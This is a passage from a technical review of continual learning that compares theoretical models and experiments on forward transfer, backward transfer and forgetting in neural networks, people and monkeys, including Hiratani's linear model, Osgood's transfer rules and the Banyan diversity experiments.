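Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, obtains simple formulas for both kinds of similarity by making the student linear. One random matrix turns a few hidden variables into inputs, and another turns the same variables into the correct answers. Both matrices may change between tasks. The correlation between the old and new input matrices is $\rho_a$, and that between the old and new answer matrices is $\rho_b$. The formulas assume far fewer hidden variables than inputs, unlimited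 data, and training until the weights settle.

On a scale where an untrained network has an error of 1, the jumpstart on the second task is

$$\rho_a(2\rho_b-\rho_a).$$

Retention is how much better than an untrained network the student still is on the first task after training on the second:

$$1-\rho_a^2(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1).$$

A retention of 1 means no forgetting, and a negative value means that the student is now worse than if it had never trained. Some values show how uneven the effects are:

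| Input similarity $\rho_a$ | Answer similarity $\rho_b$ | Jumpstart | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The worst case occurs when familiar inputs require new, unrelated answers, as when a network that reads handwritten digits has to learn an arbitrary new label for each digit. The old weights respond strongly but wrongly to the familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, the old weights produce little relevant or harmful output, so there is no jumpstart but also no forgetting. When the inputs are identical, the jumpstart becomes $2\rho_b-1$, which is positive only when $\rho_b$ exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as in the two-vector example.

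For a given similarity of answers, the jumpstart is largest when the inputs are as similar as the answers. Making the inputs more similar than that reduces it. In the table, when answer similarity is 0.5, the jumpstart falls from 0.25 to zero as the inputs go from half similar to identical.

Intermediate similarity between tasks does not always cause the most forgetting. In Hiratani's model, it does when the required answers stay the same, but even then the worst retention is 0.94. When the answers are unrelated, forgetting increases as the inputs become more alike. Intermediate similarity is therefore a poor guide to forgetting unless one knows whether it refers to the inputs or the answers.

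Hiratani checked the predictions with a nonlinear network that learned numerical codes for handwritten digits. Changing the codes while keeping the images the same pushed both transfer and retention below zero. Scrambling the pixels while keeping the codes gave high retention but no transfer. Permuted MNIST, a benchmark that scrambles pixels this way, therefore tests a fairly harmless kind of change, and a method that does well on it may still fail when the images stay the same but the correct outputs change.

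The model also predicts the effect of protecting old tasks by switching on only a random fraction $\alpha$ of the network's inputs for each task. The jumpstart becomes $\alpha\rho_a(2\rho_b-\alpha\rho_a)$, as if the inputs were less similar than they are. This reduces forgetting, but it also reduces transfer when the answers are at least as similar as the inputs. If both similarities are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, average transfer is highest with three quarters of the inputs on, while retention keeps improving as more of them are switched off. To limit the loss of transfer, Hiratani proposes measuring the starting error on the new task with the old inputs switched on. The smaller the error, the more likely the network is to reuse those inputs.

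Another method penalizes weight changes according to how much they would alter the network's answers to the first task's inputs. In Hiratani's model, this preserves performance on the old task almost perfectly without reducing the jumpstart, unless the two tasks' inputs are nearly identical. Elastic weight consolidation approximates this method with less computation by treating each weight separately. The model predicts that this approximation will be much less reliable, but in the digit test it did almost as well as a more exact version.

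### The critical task duration

Hiratani's jumpstart measures performance only at the moment of the switch. When a learner has to perform while it trains, its later performance matters too. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, measure the average lifelong error, which is a learner's expected error on the next piece of data, averaged over its lifetime. Like total reward, it depends on the whole learning curve.

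The joint learner keeps all its past data and trains on a mixture of every task so far, weighted by task length, while the independent learner resets its weights at each new task and trains only on current data. Both make the same number of updates with the same number of examples. By the tenth of ten equally long tasks, only a tenth of the joint learner's training examples come from the task it is being tested on. Comparing the two therefore tests full replay against a fresh start and does not isolate the effect of carrying over weights.

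Transfer efficiency is the independent learner's average error on a task minus the joint learner's, so a positive value means that retaining experience helped. Lanzillotta and colleagues split it into two parts. Instability, $\mathcal I$, is the joint learner's error minus the independent learner's once both have converged. It is positive if old data pulls the joint learner towards a compromise that suits the current task less well. Transient error, $\delta$, is a learner's average excess over its own converged error while it is still learning. Since each learner's average error is its converged error plus its transient error,

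$$\text{TE}=-\mathcal I+(\delta_{\text{indep}}-\delta_{\text{joint}}).$$

Instability costs the same at every step, however long the task lasts. The transient part is a warm-up cost, and its effect on the average shrinks as the task gets longer. Suppose each learner answers one test question per step. While warming up, the independent learner makes 300 more mistakes than it would at its converged accuracy, and the joint learner makes 60 more. The joint learner has an advantage of 240 mistakes. If it also converges to an accuracy four percentage points lower, it loses that advantage at a rate of four mistakes per 100 steps and breaks even after

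$$N^*=\frac{300-60}{0.04}=6{,}000\text{ steps}.$$

The critical task duration is the length beyond which retaining the old data causes more mistakes than it prevents. If tasks last 3,000 steps, retaining the data prevents 120 mistakes per task. If they last 12,000 steps, it adds 240. The earlier digit networks had a similar break-even point. When instability is zero or negative, there is no such limit, and longer tasks only dilute the benefit.

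Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the two policies on three sequences. CLEAR is the collection of photographs whose contents change gradually over a decade. MD5 consists of five unrelated image datasets, and MT10 of ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The scores are averages over the whole of training, in accuracy for images and success rate for robots:

| Sequence | Independent learner | Joint learner | Transfer efficiency |
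|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 46.5% | 68.1% | +21.6 points |
| MD5 | 47.0% | 43.0% | −4.0 points |
| MT10 | 51.4% | 27.4% | −24.0 points |

The signs of the effects matched the theory, with old data helping when tasks changed gradually and hurting when they were unrelated. The critical duration is less clear in these results, because none of the three sequences showed retained experience switching from helping to hurting. The effect was already negative on MD5 and MT10 at the shortest duration tested, and it stayed positive on CLEAR at every duration.

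On CLEAR, lengthening each task from 3,000 to 12,000 steps reduced the joint learner's advantage from 21.6 points to between 9 and 10. Lanzillotta and colleagues say the advantage shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps per task, but a strict $1/N$ decline would have left 5.4 points. The independent learner's total warm-up deficit was still growing over this range, which probably explains why the advantage shrank more slowly.

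A more controlled test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The experimenters shuffled pixels in the middle of the images or reassigned some of the labels, and varied the amount of disruption between runs. Greater disruption lowered transfer efficiency at all task durations, as expected if instability imposes a constant penalty. Changing the labels produced more instability than moving the pixels, consistent with Hiratani's asymmetry between answers and inputs.

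In a simplified version of the theory with quadratic losses, how much of the past a learner should keep depends on how the best weights move from task to task. If they stay within a fixed region, keeping everything is eventually best. If they drift steadily in one direction, only the current task is worth keeping. If they wander at random, it is best to keep a limited window of recent tasks, and the window shrinks as tasks get longer. In one simulation of random drift, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted a single step, 17 at 10 steps, two at 100 and one at 1,000.

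### Conditions for improving old tasks

The condition for backward transfer in the two-vector example requires knowing the correct weights for both tasks. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses conditions on gradients, which a learner can calculate. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the old task's loss at the end of its training, and $g_B$ the gradient of the new task's loss at the same weights.

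Their "sufficient projection" condition asks whether the new task would change anything that matters to the old one. In a linear layer, a weight change at right angles to all of task A's inputs leaves the answers on task A unchanged. Only the rest of the change, which lies in the space spanned by those inputs, can help or harm. If $P_A$ picks out that part, the condition is

$$\lVert P_A g_B\rVert\ge\epsilon_1\lVert g_B\rVert$$

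for some threshold $\epsilon_1$ between 0 and 1. The "positive correlation" condition then asks whether the change is in a helpful direction:

$$\langle g_A,g_B\rangle\ge\epsilon_2\lVert g_A\rVert\lVert g_B\rVert.$$

Lin and colleagues prove that if the new task's gradient keeps satisfying the correlation condition for $n$ steps, the old task's loss ends no higher than it began, provided the step size is at most

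$$\frac{4\epsilon_2\lVert g_A\rVert}{HG\,n^{3/2}}.$$

Here $G$ bounds the size of the gradients and $H$ reflects how quickly they can change. The maximum step size shrinks to zero with $g_A$, the old task's remaining gradient after training. At a perfect solution $g_A$ is zero, so the theorem allows no movement, as in the two-vector example. The step size limit also falls faster than the number of steps rises, so the guarantee covers only a small region around the old weights.

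CUBER, a training method based on these conditions, checks them separately in each layer. It lets the new task alter weights that matter to a positively correlated old task, and stops allowing this when the correlation falls below the threshold. It stores the old task's gradient, so it doesn't need the old data. Backward transfer was +0.13 points on one image sequence and +0.23 on another, while the closest earlier method lost 0.9 and 0.5 points. CUBER thus protected well against forgetting but improved the old tasks very little. The theory would suggest small gains if the networks had nearly finished learning each task before moving on, but the experiments did not vary the amount of training to check this.

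Benavides-Prado and Riddle (2022) argue for partial training in *A Theory for Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*. In their theory, tasks are related if a known set of transformations can turn examples of one into examples of another. Related tasks narrow the set of solutions worth considering, and later tasks benefit from this better-chosen set. They define backward transfer as returning to an old task, with its own data, after learning a new one, which is easier than improving the old task without seeing its data again.

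Their test used small networks with ten hidden units and four functions: the straight lines $-3x+10$, $-3x-5$ and $-6x-12$, and the curve $x^2$. Each network had 30 noisy examples per function, some of them reserved for testing. It trained only partly on the function that supplied the knowledge, then fully on the function that received it. The scores are $R^2$, the share of variation that the network explains, averaged over ten repeats:

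| Function learned | Help from | $R^2$ alone | $R^2$ with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3x-5$ | $-3x+10$ | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| $-6x-12$ | both other lines | 0.896 | 0.914 |
| $-3x+10$, relearned | $-3x-5$ | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| $-3x+10$, relearned | both other lines | 0.846 | 0.964 |
| $x^2$ | $-3x+10$ | 0.783 | 0.432 |
| $-3x+10$, relearned | $x^2$ | 0.846 | 0.704 |

The related lines helped one another, and the unrelated curve did harm in both directions. These are final scores, so they don't measure a jumpstart. The gains from returning to the first line were about six times as large as those from forward transfer, although Benavides-Prado and Riddle had expected backward transfer to give smaller benefits.

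The paper presents partial training as its main finding, on the grounds that it leaves the network flexible enough to use what it has learned. The published scores include no runs with full training on the earlier function, so they don't show that stopping early made the difference. The two-vector example offers some support, since stopping task A early can turn harmful forward transfer into a small benefit. But in that example, the unfinished learning relevant to forward transfer is on the task that supplies the knowledge, while for backward transfer it is on the old task that might improve.

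The theory's guarantee is weaker than the experiment suggests. Under one of its central inequalities, a task's error after more related tasks can exceed its error after fewer by only a small margin. This limits the possible harm but does not prove that additional tasks help, because the error could stay the same or rise slightly.

A newer bound has a similar limitation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, consider one predictor $h$ applied to two tasks. Its error on task B is at most

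$$\epsilon_A(h)+d(D_A,D_B)+\text{label disagreement},$$

where $\epsilon_A(h)$ is its error on task A and $d$ is a distance between the two tasks' input distributions. Label disagreement is the average difference between the correct answers that the two tasks assign to the same input. Swapping A and B gives the corresponding bound for backward transfer. Shai Ben-David and co-workers proved an inequality of the same form in 2010 for moving a classifier from one body of data to another, so the novelty lies mainly in applying it to sequential learning.

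The bound separates the effect of changed inputs from the effect of changed labels without assuming a linear network. It could also guarantee a jumpstart. If a network has 4% error on handwritten digits, the distance to scanned receipts is 0.30 and the labels agree, then its error on the receipts is at most 4% + 30% = 34%, far below the 90% expected from guessing. However, the distance has to cover every possible predictor. By that measure, the two datasets are probably almost as far apart as they can be, so the bound doesn't guarantee a jumpstart on the receipts.

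The bound also doesn't include the error of a fresh learner after training, so it can't show by itself that earlier tasks improved final performance. In the two-vector example with an overlap of 0.8, the answers differ, yet performance on task B starts higher than it would from zero weights and ends just as high. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' further claim that both added terms must be zero to rule out negative transfer.

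The practical result is a test of task similarity that compares the internal features a network produces for old and new tasks. When Wang and colleagues replaced their distance measure with a Euclidean one, average accuracy fell by 1.7 to 9.9 points on six task sequences. This supports their choice of measure but doesn't test the bound. They also ran CUBER on four sequences of similar tasks, where its backward transfer ranged from −1.3 to +2.2 points, so Lin and colleagues' conditions did not reliably produce improvement even among related tasks.

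### What the models leave out

Most of these results concern squared error or another loss, while experimenters usually report accuracy, and the two can disagree about whether transfer is positive. Suppose the inputs in the two-vector example follow a normal distribution and the learner only has to give the sign of $b\cdot x$. After training on task A, it answers correctly with probability

$$1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

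With an overlap of 0.3, starting accuracy is about 60%, against a chance level of 50%. The same weights had a squared error of 1.4, worse than answering zero every time, because their predictions often have the right sign but the wrong size. In this example, any positive overlap gives a jumpstart in accuracy, and the threshold of 1/2 applies only to squared error. A prediction of negative transfer in Hiratani's model is therefore no reason to expect a classifier to start below chance.

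The linear models also have no poor solutions where training can get stuck. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' analysis, a learner that keeps its old weights but not its old data converges to the same error as one that resets, so the old weights affect only how fast it learns. Real networks that keep their old weights can end up worse than fresh ones, as in the warm-starting experiments. Lee and colleagues show that even a student network with two hidden units can get stuck this way. A model that rules this out can't predict loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn.

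With few or noisy examples, a network may fit its training data for task A perfectly while its weights are still some distance from $a$. The training gradient is then zero, so the weights move no further under the theorem of Lin and colleagues, but test accuracy could still improve. Examples from a related task might supply the missing information. Long training on an old task therefore does not rule out later improvement, especially if the old dataset was small.

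Finally, the models assume that task similarity is known. Hiratani sets $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ in advance, and Lee and colleagues choose the angle between their teachers. Nobody has such values for real data such as handwriting and shop receipts, and the similarity that matters depends partly on which features the network has learned. Experimenters can match the models' conditions more closely by constructing tasks with known similarities, as they have done with both networks and people.

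## Experiments with people and animals

In 1901, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported experiments on whether practice at one task improves performance on others. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles from 10 to 100 square centimeters and learned the true area after each guess. Before and after this training, they took tests in which they estimated areas without feedback. All but one improved more on shapes like those they had practiced than on different shapes, and some did not improve on the tests at all.

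Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improvement on one task rarely carries over in full to another, however similar the two are, and that it probably carries over only when the tasks share "identical elements", such as ideas or habits. For example, someone who learns that they underestimate the size of rectangles can correct for this when judging triangles. The theory is hard to refute, because almost any two tasks share some element that could explain transfer after the fact.

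These tests measured people's ability right after training, so the results concern starting performance. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that practice might help people improve faster afterwards even if it didn't raise their starting performance. They had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gains may come from taking the test twice.

In 1949, Charles Osgood proposed more specific rules for tasks that link stimuli to responses, such as memorizing pairs of nonsense syllables. His rules depend on whether the similarity lies in the stimuli or the responses, and he thought that they applied equally to forward and backward transfer:

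| Old and new stimuli | Old and new responses | Effect in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | The same | Helpful, and more so as the stimuli become more similar |
| The same | Different | Harmful, but less so as the responses become more similar |
| Similar | Different | Harmful, and more so as the stimuli become more similar |
| Unrelated | Any | None |

In one of the experiments behind these rules, people memorized pairs such as *req–kiv*, which made it easier to learn *reb–kiv* and harder to learn *req–vor*. In another, Hovland conditioned people to show a skin response to one tone and then played them other tones. They responded more strongly the closer a new tone was to the original, which is a jumpstart because they had not been trained on the new tones.

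Some earlier psychologists had concluded that interference grows with similarity. It would then be greatest when people practice the same pair again, yet repetition is how people ordinarily learn. To resolve this paradox, Osgood proposed that the effect changes smoothly from harm to help as responses become nearly identical. Hiratani's linear model has a similar pattern, with the worst results when familiar inputs require unrelated answers.

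Osgood's claim that the same rules apply in both directions is less well supported. In an experiment by Bugelski, people learned pairs such as *toc–nem*, followed by three more lists. One group kept the old stimuli with new responses (*toc–rul*), while the other had new stimuli too (*cos–rul*). Both groups showed slight, statistically insignificant positive transfer to the later lists. When they relearned the first list, the group with repeated stimuli did markedly worse, while the other group continued to improve. Osgood attributed the lack of negative forward transfer to general practice, since people were also learning how to learn nonsense syllables. This explanation is plausible, but it means his rules leave out a kind of transfer that can occur even when the stimuli are unrelated.

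### Learning how to learn

Harry Harlow studied this kind of transfer in monkeys, also in a 1949 paper. He gave them 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which earned a reward. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that their average accuracy on the second trial rose from 52% for the first eight problems to over 90% for the last 112. Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010), in *Structure learning in action*, put the later figure above 95%.

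On the first trial of each problem, the monkeys had to guess, because nothing about the new objects indicated which one was correct. Experience could not raise their starting accuracy above 50%, but it taught them to use the result of the guess. The best strategy is to keep choosing the first object if it earned a reward and switch if it did not. Harlow's result therefore shows much faster learning without a jumpstart. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that three experienced macaques scored 50% to 53% on their first exposure to new problems and 80% to 92% on the second.

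A jumpstart is possible when the problems share a clue to the answer. In a 1963 experiment that Medin describes, Harlow and two colleagues first put some of the objects in the monkeys' home cages. These familiar objects were always correct for one group and always wrong for another. Both groups beat chance on the first trial of problems that included one familiar object. For a third group, familiarity did not predict the answer. Those monkeys did no better on first trials than monkeys without the home-cage experience, and did worse on later trials.

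Animals may learn later tasks faster without starting them more accurately, even when a jumpstart is possible. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) describes an experiment in which three rats chose among three scented balls. Two balls had the same scent and the odd one out was always correct, so a rat that understood the rule could have solved new problems on the first trial. The rats stayed at chance on first trials, but on problems 16 to 30 they were correct on 87% of second trials. They had learned to use feedback from the first trial without learning the rule.

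Harlow doubted that his monkeys still remembered the answers to their old problems. Later studies in Medin's review suggest that monkeys can remember many such answers. In one, experimenters unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, and young monkeys still beat chance on the first trial. In another, four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs of objects and scored about 90% when tested 30 to 210 days later. Learning new problems does not have to make an animal forget old ones, at least when each problem has its own objects.

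What people learn from a series of tasks also depends on how the tasks vary. Braun and colleagues describe experiments in which people reached for targets in virtual reality while the display rotated the apparent movement of their hands. People who had practiced many different rotations learned a new one faster. Others had extensive practice with rotations mixed with stretches and shears, and they learned the new rotation no faster than beginners. According to Braun and colleagues, only the people who practiced pure rotations could discover that they needed to adjust just one number, the angle.

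Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Baxter and Gaffan (2006), in *Asymmetry of attentional set in rhesus monkeys learning colour and shape discriminations*, trained eight monkeys to choose between colored letters, numbers and symbols. For five monkeys, color determined the correct choice in the first six problems, and for the other three, shape did. Each group then switched to the other feature. Monkeys that moved from shape to color averaged 18 errors before reaching 90% accuracy, while those that moved from color to shape averaged 117. On the very first problems, the averages were much closer, with 187 errors for color and 217 for shape.

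Baxter and Gaffan suggest that the monkeys could ignore shape while learning about color, but not color while learning about shape. A monkey might have learned that a red A and a green A both earn rewards without learning that color is irrelevant. With so few animals, they could not rule out that one feature was easier to learn than the other. The result concerns learning speed rather than starting accuracy, since the monkeys had to guess at the start of each new problem. Still, a symmetric measure of similarity, such as the overlap between two weight vectors in a linear model, could not predict this asymmetry.

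### Transfer and interference in the same people

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) measured performance both at the start of a new task and on a later return to an old one. Their 305 participants learned where six fictional plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter. In task A, every plant's winter location was the same angle from its summer location, for example 120° clockwise. Participants always gave the summer location first and saw the correct answer before they gave the winter one. Anyone who knew the rule could therefore work out the winter location of a plant they had never seen.

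After 120 trials of task A, participants began task B, which had six new plants and also lasted 120 trials. They were not told that the task had changed. The rule stayed the same for 103 participants (the Same group), shifted by 30° for 101 (Near), and shifted by 180° for another 101 (Far). Everyone then returned to the plants from task A. They still received feedback on summer locations, but not on winter ones, so the retest could show which rule they used without teaching it again.

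Accuracy was 100% for an exact answer and 0% for one on the opposite side of the circle, and random answers averaged 50%. Holton and colleagues report that winter accuracy fell from the last round of task A to the first round of task B by about 24 percentage points less in the Same group than in the Far group, and by about 18 points less in the Near group than in the Far group. Combined with their other reported averages, these differences imply that the Same and Near groups began task B at roughly 70% to 75%, and the Far group at about 50%.

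These differences show that rule similarity affected early performance, but not how much task A contributed, because every group learned task A first. The first round also included feedback after each of the six plants, so a quick learner could have discovered task B's rule before the round ended. A group that started with task B might therefore have averaged more than 50%, in which case task A put the Far group at a disadvantage.

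When people returned to task A, Holton and colleagues estimated how often each person used rule B instead of rule A. They left out the 14% of people in the Near and Far groups who had never learned rule B. The estimated share of rule B answers was about 20 percentage points higher in the Near group than in the Far group. The Same group had no new rule that could interfere. Greater similarity between the tasks thus improved the start on task B across all three groups, but it caused more interference only when the rules were similar without being identical.

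Osgood's rules do not easily explain this result, because all the plants in task B were new and the rules predict no transfer between unrelated stimuli. The participants evidently carried over a relation between the two locations as well as responses to particular plants.

Holton and colleagues also trained a linear network on each participant's exact sequence of trials, repeated 100 times per task because networks learn more slowly than people. Each plant had its own input, so the networks needed a hidden layer, which had 50 units, to share anything between plants.

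In the Near condition, networks lost 17 points at the switch, almost exactly the loss expected from applying the old rule, since an error of 30° lowers accuracy by 30/180 of the scale. In the Far condition, they started about 80 points lower than in the Near condition. They had almost mastered task A, so their starting accuracy on task B was close to zero, far below chance. The old rule gave them nearly the worst possible answers in the Far condition, whereas people scored close to chance.

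When retested on task A, the Near networks used rule B throughout, while the Far networks returned to rule A. In their hidden layers, the Near networks represented both tasks in the same two-dimensional space, so learning rule B overwrote rule A. The Far networks built a separate space at right angles to the first, which took longer but preserved the old rule. This matches the theory that networks reuse hidden features for similar tasks and recruit new ones for dissimilar tasks.

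### Lumpers and splitters

The Near group's average combines two kinds of people. Of the 80 who learned rule B, 38 mostly applied it when they returned to task A, and 42 mostly went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first kind "lumpers" and the second "splitters", after Charles Darwin's names for naturalists who merged species and those who divided them.

They compared these people with two kinds of network. A "rich" network starts with very small weights and reshapes its hidden features to fit the structure of the task. A "lazy" network starts with large random weights, which already give each plant a distinctive pattern of activity, so it can learn mainly by adjusting its output weights while its features stay nearly fixed.

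| Measure in the Near condition | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy at the start of task B | 6 points | 21 points | 17 points | 43 points |
| Winter accuracy on a plant without winter feedback | 81% | 69% | 94% | 59% |
| Summer accuracy in task A | 60% | 67% | 65% | 69% |

Lumpers started better on task B and were better at applying the rule to a task A plant whose winter location they had never seen. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer locations, which could not be worked out from a rule, so lumpers were not simply paying more attention. Splitters also remembered more accurately whether a plant came from the first or second half of the experiment (90% correct, against 76% for lumpers). Rich and lazy networks differed in the same directions on the three measures in the table.

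Holton and colleagues consider it possible that lumpers relied on the rule and splitters relied more on memory. This simpler description fits the lazy networks well. However, people behaving like the networks does not show that their brains use similar features, and starting weights have no obvious biological equivalent. The experiment also did not test whether the same people would be lumpers on a different task.

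Experiments like this let researchers set the similarity between tasks exactly and measure transfer in real learners, but researchers can't erase an adult's prior knowledge the way they can reset a neural network to random weights. The participants already knew about circles, seasons and angles, and some may have been more used to looking for rules than others. The session took about 35 minutes, which was too short to show how sleep or months of practice might change the balance between transfer and interference.

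### Learning similar tasks together

Similar tasks can also interfere while people are still learning them. Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning in brains*, asked 54 people to predict whether a seed would grow or die. The answer depended on the amounts of sun and water for one kind of seed, and on the seed's position on a map for the other. Half the participants could use the same relation between the two relevant features in both tasks, while the other half needed a different relation in each.

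Menghi and colleagues expected the shared structure to help, but the people who had it averaged 60% correct during training, against 67% for the others. The gap narrowed in a later test and was no longer statistically significant. The group with the shared structure may have done worse because they had to learn to keep the two tasks apart. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, their activity patterns for the two tasks were positively correlated during training but negatively correlated by the test, as they were in the other group.

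Menghi and colleagues mixed the two tasks throughout training, so neither came first and the experiment could not measure a jumpstart. Their finding that similarity slowed learning therefore does not contradict the better start of Holton and colleagues' Near group. Menghi and colleagues suggest that mixing the tasks may explain the slower learning. Another possible reason is that every trial showed both sets of features, and participants had to ignore one. Neither team compared mixed with sequential training.

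Menghi and colleagues also trained networks, varying how much the two tasks' input features overlapped. With completely separate features, networks learned equally fast whether or not the tasks shared a structure. With identical features, they learned much faster when the structure was the same, because they could treat the two tasks as one. With partly overlapping features, they learned faster when the structures differed, as the human participants had.

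## Experiments that vary task similarity and diversity in neural networks

Experimenters who build their own tasks can vary how similar the tasks are, or how many different tasks a network trains on, and keep everything else the same. Early experiments of this kind measured forgetting rather than starting accuracy.

### Image tasks of graded similarity

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn, with seemingly contradictory results. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two animals, such as deer and dogs, and then either two more animals or two vehicles. It forgot less when the second task also used animals. In another, the first task had four classes (deer, dogs, ships and trucks) and the second had cats and horses. The network forgot more about the animals, which resembled the new classes, than about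 the vehicles.

Ramasesh and colleagues' explanation is that the first task determines which features the network learns. A network trained only to separate deer from dogs does not need to represent animals and vehicles differently, so planes and cars activate much the same features as animals do. A network trained to sort deer, dogs, ships and trucks learns different features for animals and vehicles, so later training on cats and horses has less effect on how it classifies ships and trucks.

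They formalize this with a simple model in which the features stay fixed after the first task and only the output weights change. One step of training on the second task changes the output for an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},$$

where $x'$ runs over the new images, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss and $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much the features of the two images overlap. With no overlap, the old answers stay the same. If the second task simply repeats the first, the overlap is large, but the network is only getting more practice at the same answers. Forgetting requires both overlapping features and different answers, so it should be worst somewhere between unrelated and identical tasks.

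Two further experiments support this. In the first, adding a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encourages the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, reduced forgetting. In the second, Ramasesh and colleagues made the second task by blending the images and labels of old and new examples. As they increased the share of new examples, forgetting rose and then fell. Lee and colleagues reproduced the effect in two-layer networks before developing their teacher-student theory.

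The forgotten information was mostly still in the network. In one architecture, accuracy on the first five classes of a ten-class dataset fell from 77% to 59% after training on the other five. A linear classifier fitted to the network's internal activity still reached 76%, compared with 42% for one fitted to the activity of an untrained network. Most of the damage was in the layers nearest the output.

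Ramasesh and colleagues trained one network on the first task for 270 epochs, and another for 90 epochs on the first task, 90 on the second and 90 on the first again. The second network ended with higher accuracy on the first task, most clearly in one of the three architectures tested, although it had spent a third of its training on other classes. Its accuracy on the first task had dropped sharply while it trained on the second, so the second task helped it relearn the first but did not produce backward transfer in the usual sense.

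These experiments reveal little about jumpstarts. The ten-class experiment gave each task its own output head, so starting accuracy on the second task would have been about chance. A separate experiment kept the labels fixed but changed the animals they covered, for example by replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons under the label "medium mammals". That would allow a jumpstart, but the analysis concerns forgetting. The network forgot bears and leopards, whose images had not changed, more than the non-animal classes.

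Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate similarity. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, trained recurrent networks on the plant-location tasks that Holton and colleagues had given to people. When the starting weights were small, a single network lost the most accuracy on task A after learning the Far rule, whereas the linear networks of Holton and colleagues had preserved the old rule in that condition. The accuracy scale explains part of the difference, since wrongly applying the new rule lowers accuracy much more when the rules are far apart. But a separate estimate of how often the network used the new rule rose in both the Near and Far conditions. A network with a separate recurrent module for each task kept task A largely intact in every condition.

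The effect of a pair of tasks therefore depends on the network as well as the tasks. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) accounts for this by scoring similarity with a measure based on training rather than by subject matter. Its eight pairs of language tasks had similarity scores from 0.05 to 0.44, and backward transfer rose almost in step with them, from −0.47 to +1.92. Backward transfer did not dip at intermediate similarity, but the eight pairs are a selection, and none was close to identical.

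### Banyan

A learner may also benefit from variety in its earlier tasks. Seth and colleagues built a simulated world called Banyan to study this in reinforcement learning. An agent moves around a small grid of walls and objects and earns a reward for producing a goal object. It may have to merge two objects into a third by placing them side by side, or transform a single object, and then use the result in another step. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal, but not the recipe. If a wrong merge uses up an object that the recipe needs, the attempt ends with a penalty.

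Seth and colleagues can vary three parts of a task independently: the layout (how the walls are arranged), the object assignment (which objects the recipe uses), and the topology (which steps the recipe has and which products each step needs). Only a new topology requires a new order of steps.

Recipes come in six depths. At the first, the agent only has to pick up a goal object that is already on the grid, while at the sixth it has to make a long chain of intermediate products. The reported success rates average over all six depths, so an agent can score above zero without combining anything.

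In the first experiment, agents trained on two pools of tasks for 100 million steps each. The first pool varied one part of the task at a time, with between one and 10,000 layouts or object assignments, or between one and 256 topologies. The second pool always contained 10,000 new layouts or object assignments, or 256 new topologies. Seth and colleagues measured the transfer gap, which is starting success on the second pool minus final success on the first:

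$$\Delta=S_{\text{start}}(d_2)-S_{\text{end}}(d_1).$$

A gap of −0.4 means that success fell by 40 percentage points at the switch.

More diversity in the first pool moved the gap towards zero for all three parts. This held for both PPO, a learning algorithm that adjusts the agent's behavior directly, and PQN, one that learns to predict the value of each action. After more diverse training, PQN's initial predictions for the second pool were also more accurate. More accurate predictions would explain better starting performance, but not why diversity improves the predictions.

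After training on the second pool, agents succeeded markedly more often on the first if it had contained more topologies, but having more layouts or objects in it made no visible difference. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse one order of steps across many layouts and objects, but needs a different order for every topology and so has to learn more about how recipes work.

They repeated the experiment in PointMass, where an agent steers a point around a continuous arena and brings objects to a station that merges them. Increasing the number of object assignments from one to 1,000 reduced the gap from about −0.95 to −0.5 and improved backward transfer from about −0.8 to roughly zero. Success still fell by about 50 points at the switch, and long recipes can't explain this remaining loss because recipes in PointMass have at most two levels.

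### Ten pools in a row

An agent that starts well on one new pool may not keep improving over many. Seth and colleagues next trained PPO agents on ten pools in turn, again for 100 million steps per pool. Each pool had $n$ new recipes of the greatest depth, simpler versions of each recipe, and $n$ new layouts. The largest pools, with $n = 256$, therefore had 65,536 combinations of full recipe and layout.

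Greater diversity again moved the transfer gap towards zero at every switch. But beyond 16 recipes and layouts, it lowered final success on the tenth pool:

| Recipes and layouts per pool | Final success on the tenth pool |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.81 |

At diversity 16, final success rose from about 0.69 on the first pool to 0.94 on the tenth. At diversity 256, it rose from 0.77 on the first pool to 0.79 on the third and 0.81 on the tenth. Every agent is a fresh learner on its first pool, so if the pools are equally hard, experience with nine earlier pools raised final success by about 25 percentage points at diversity 16 but only about four at diversity 256.

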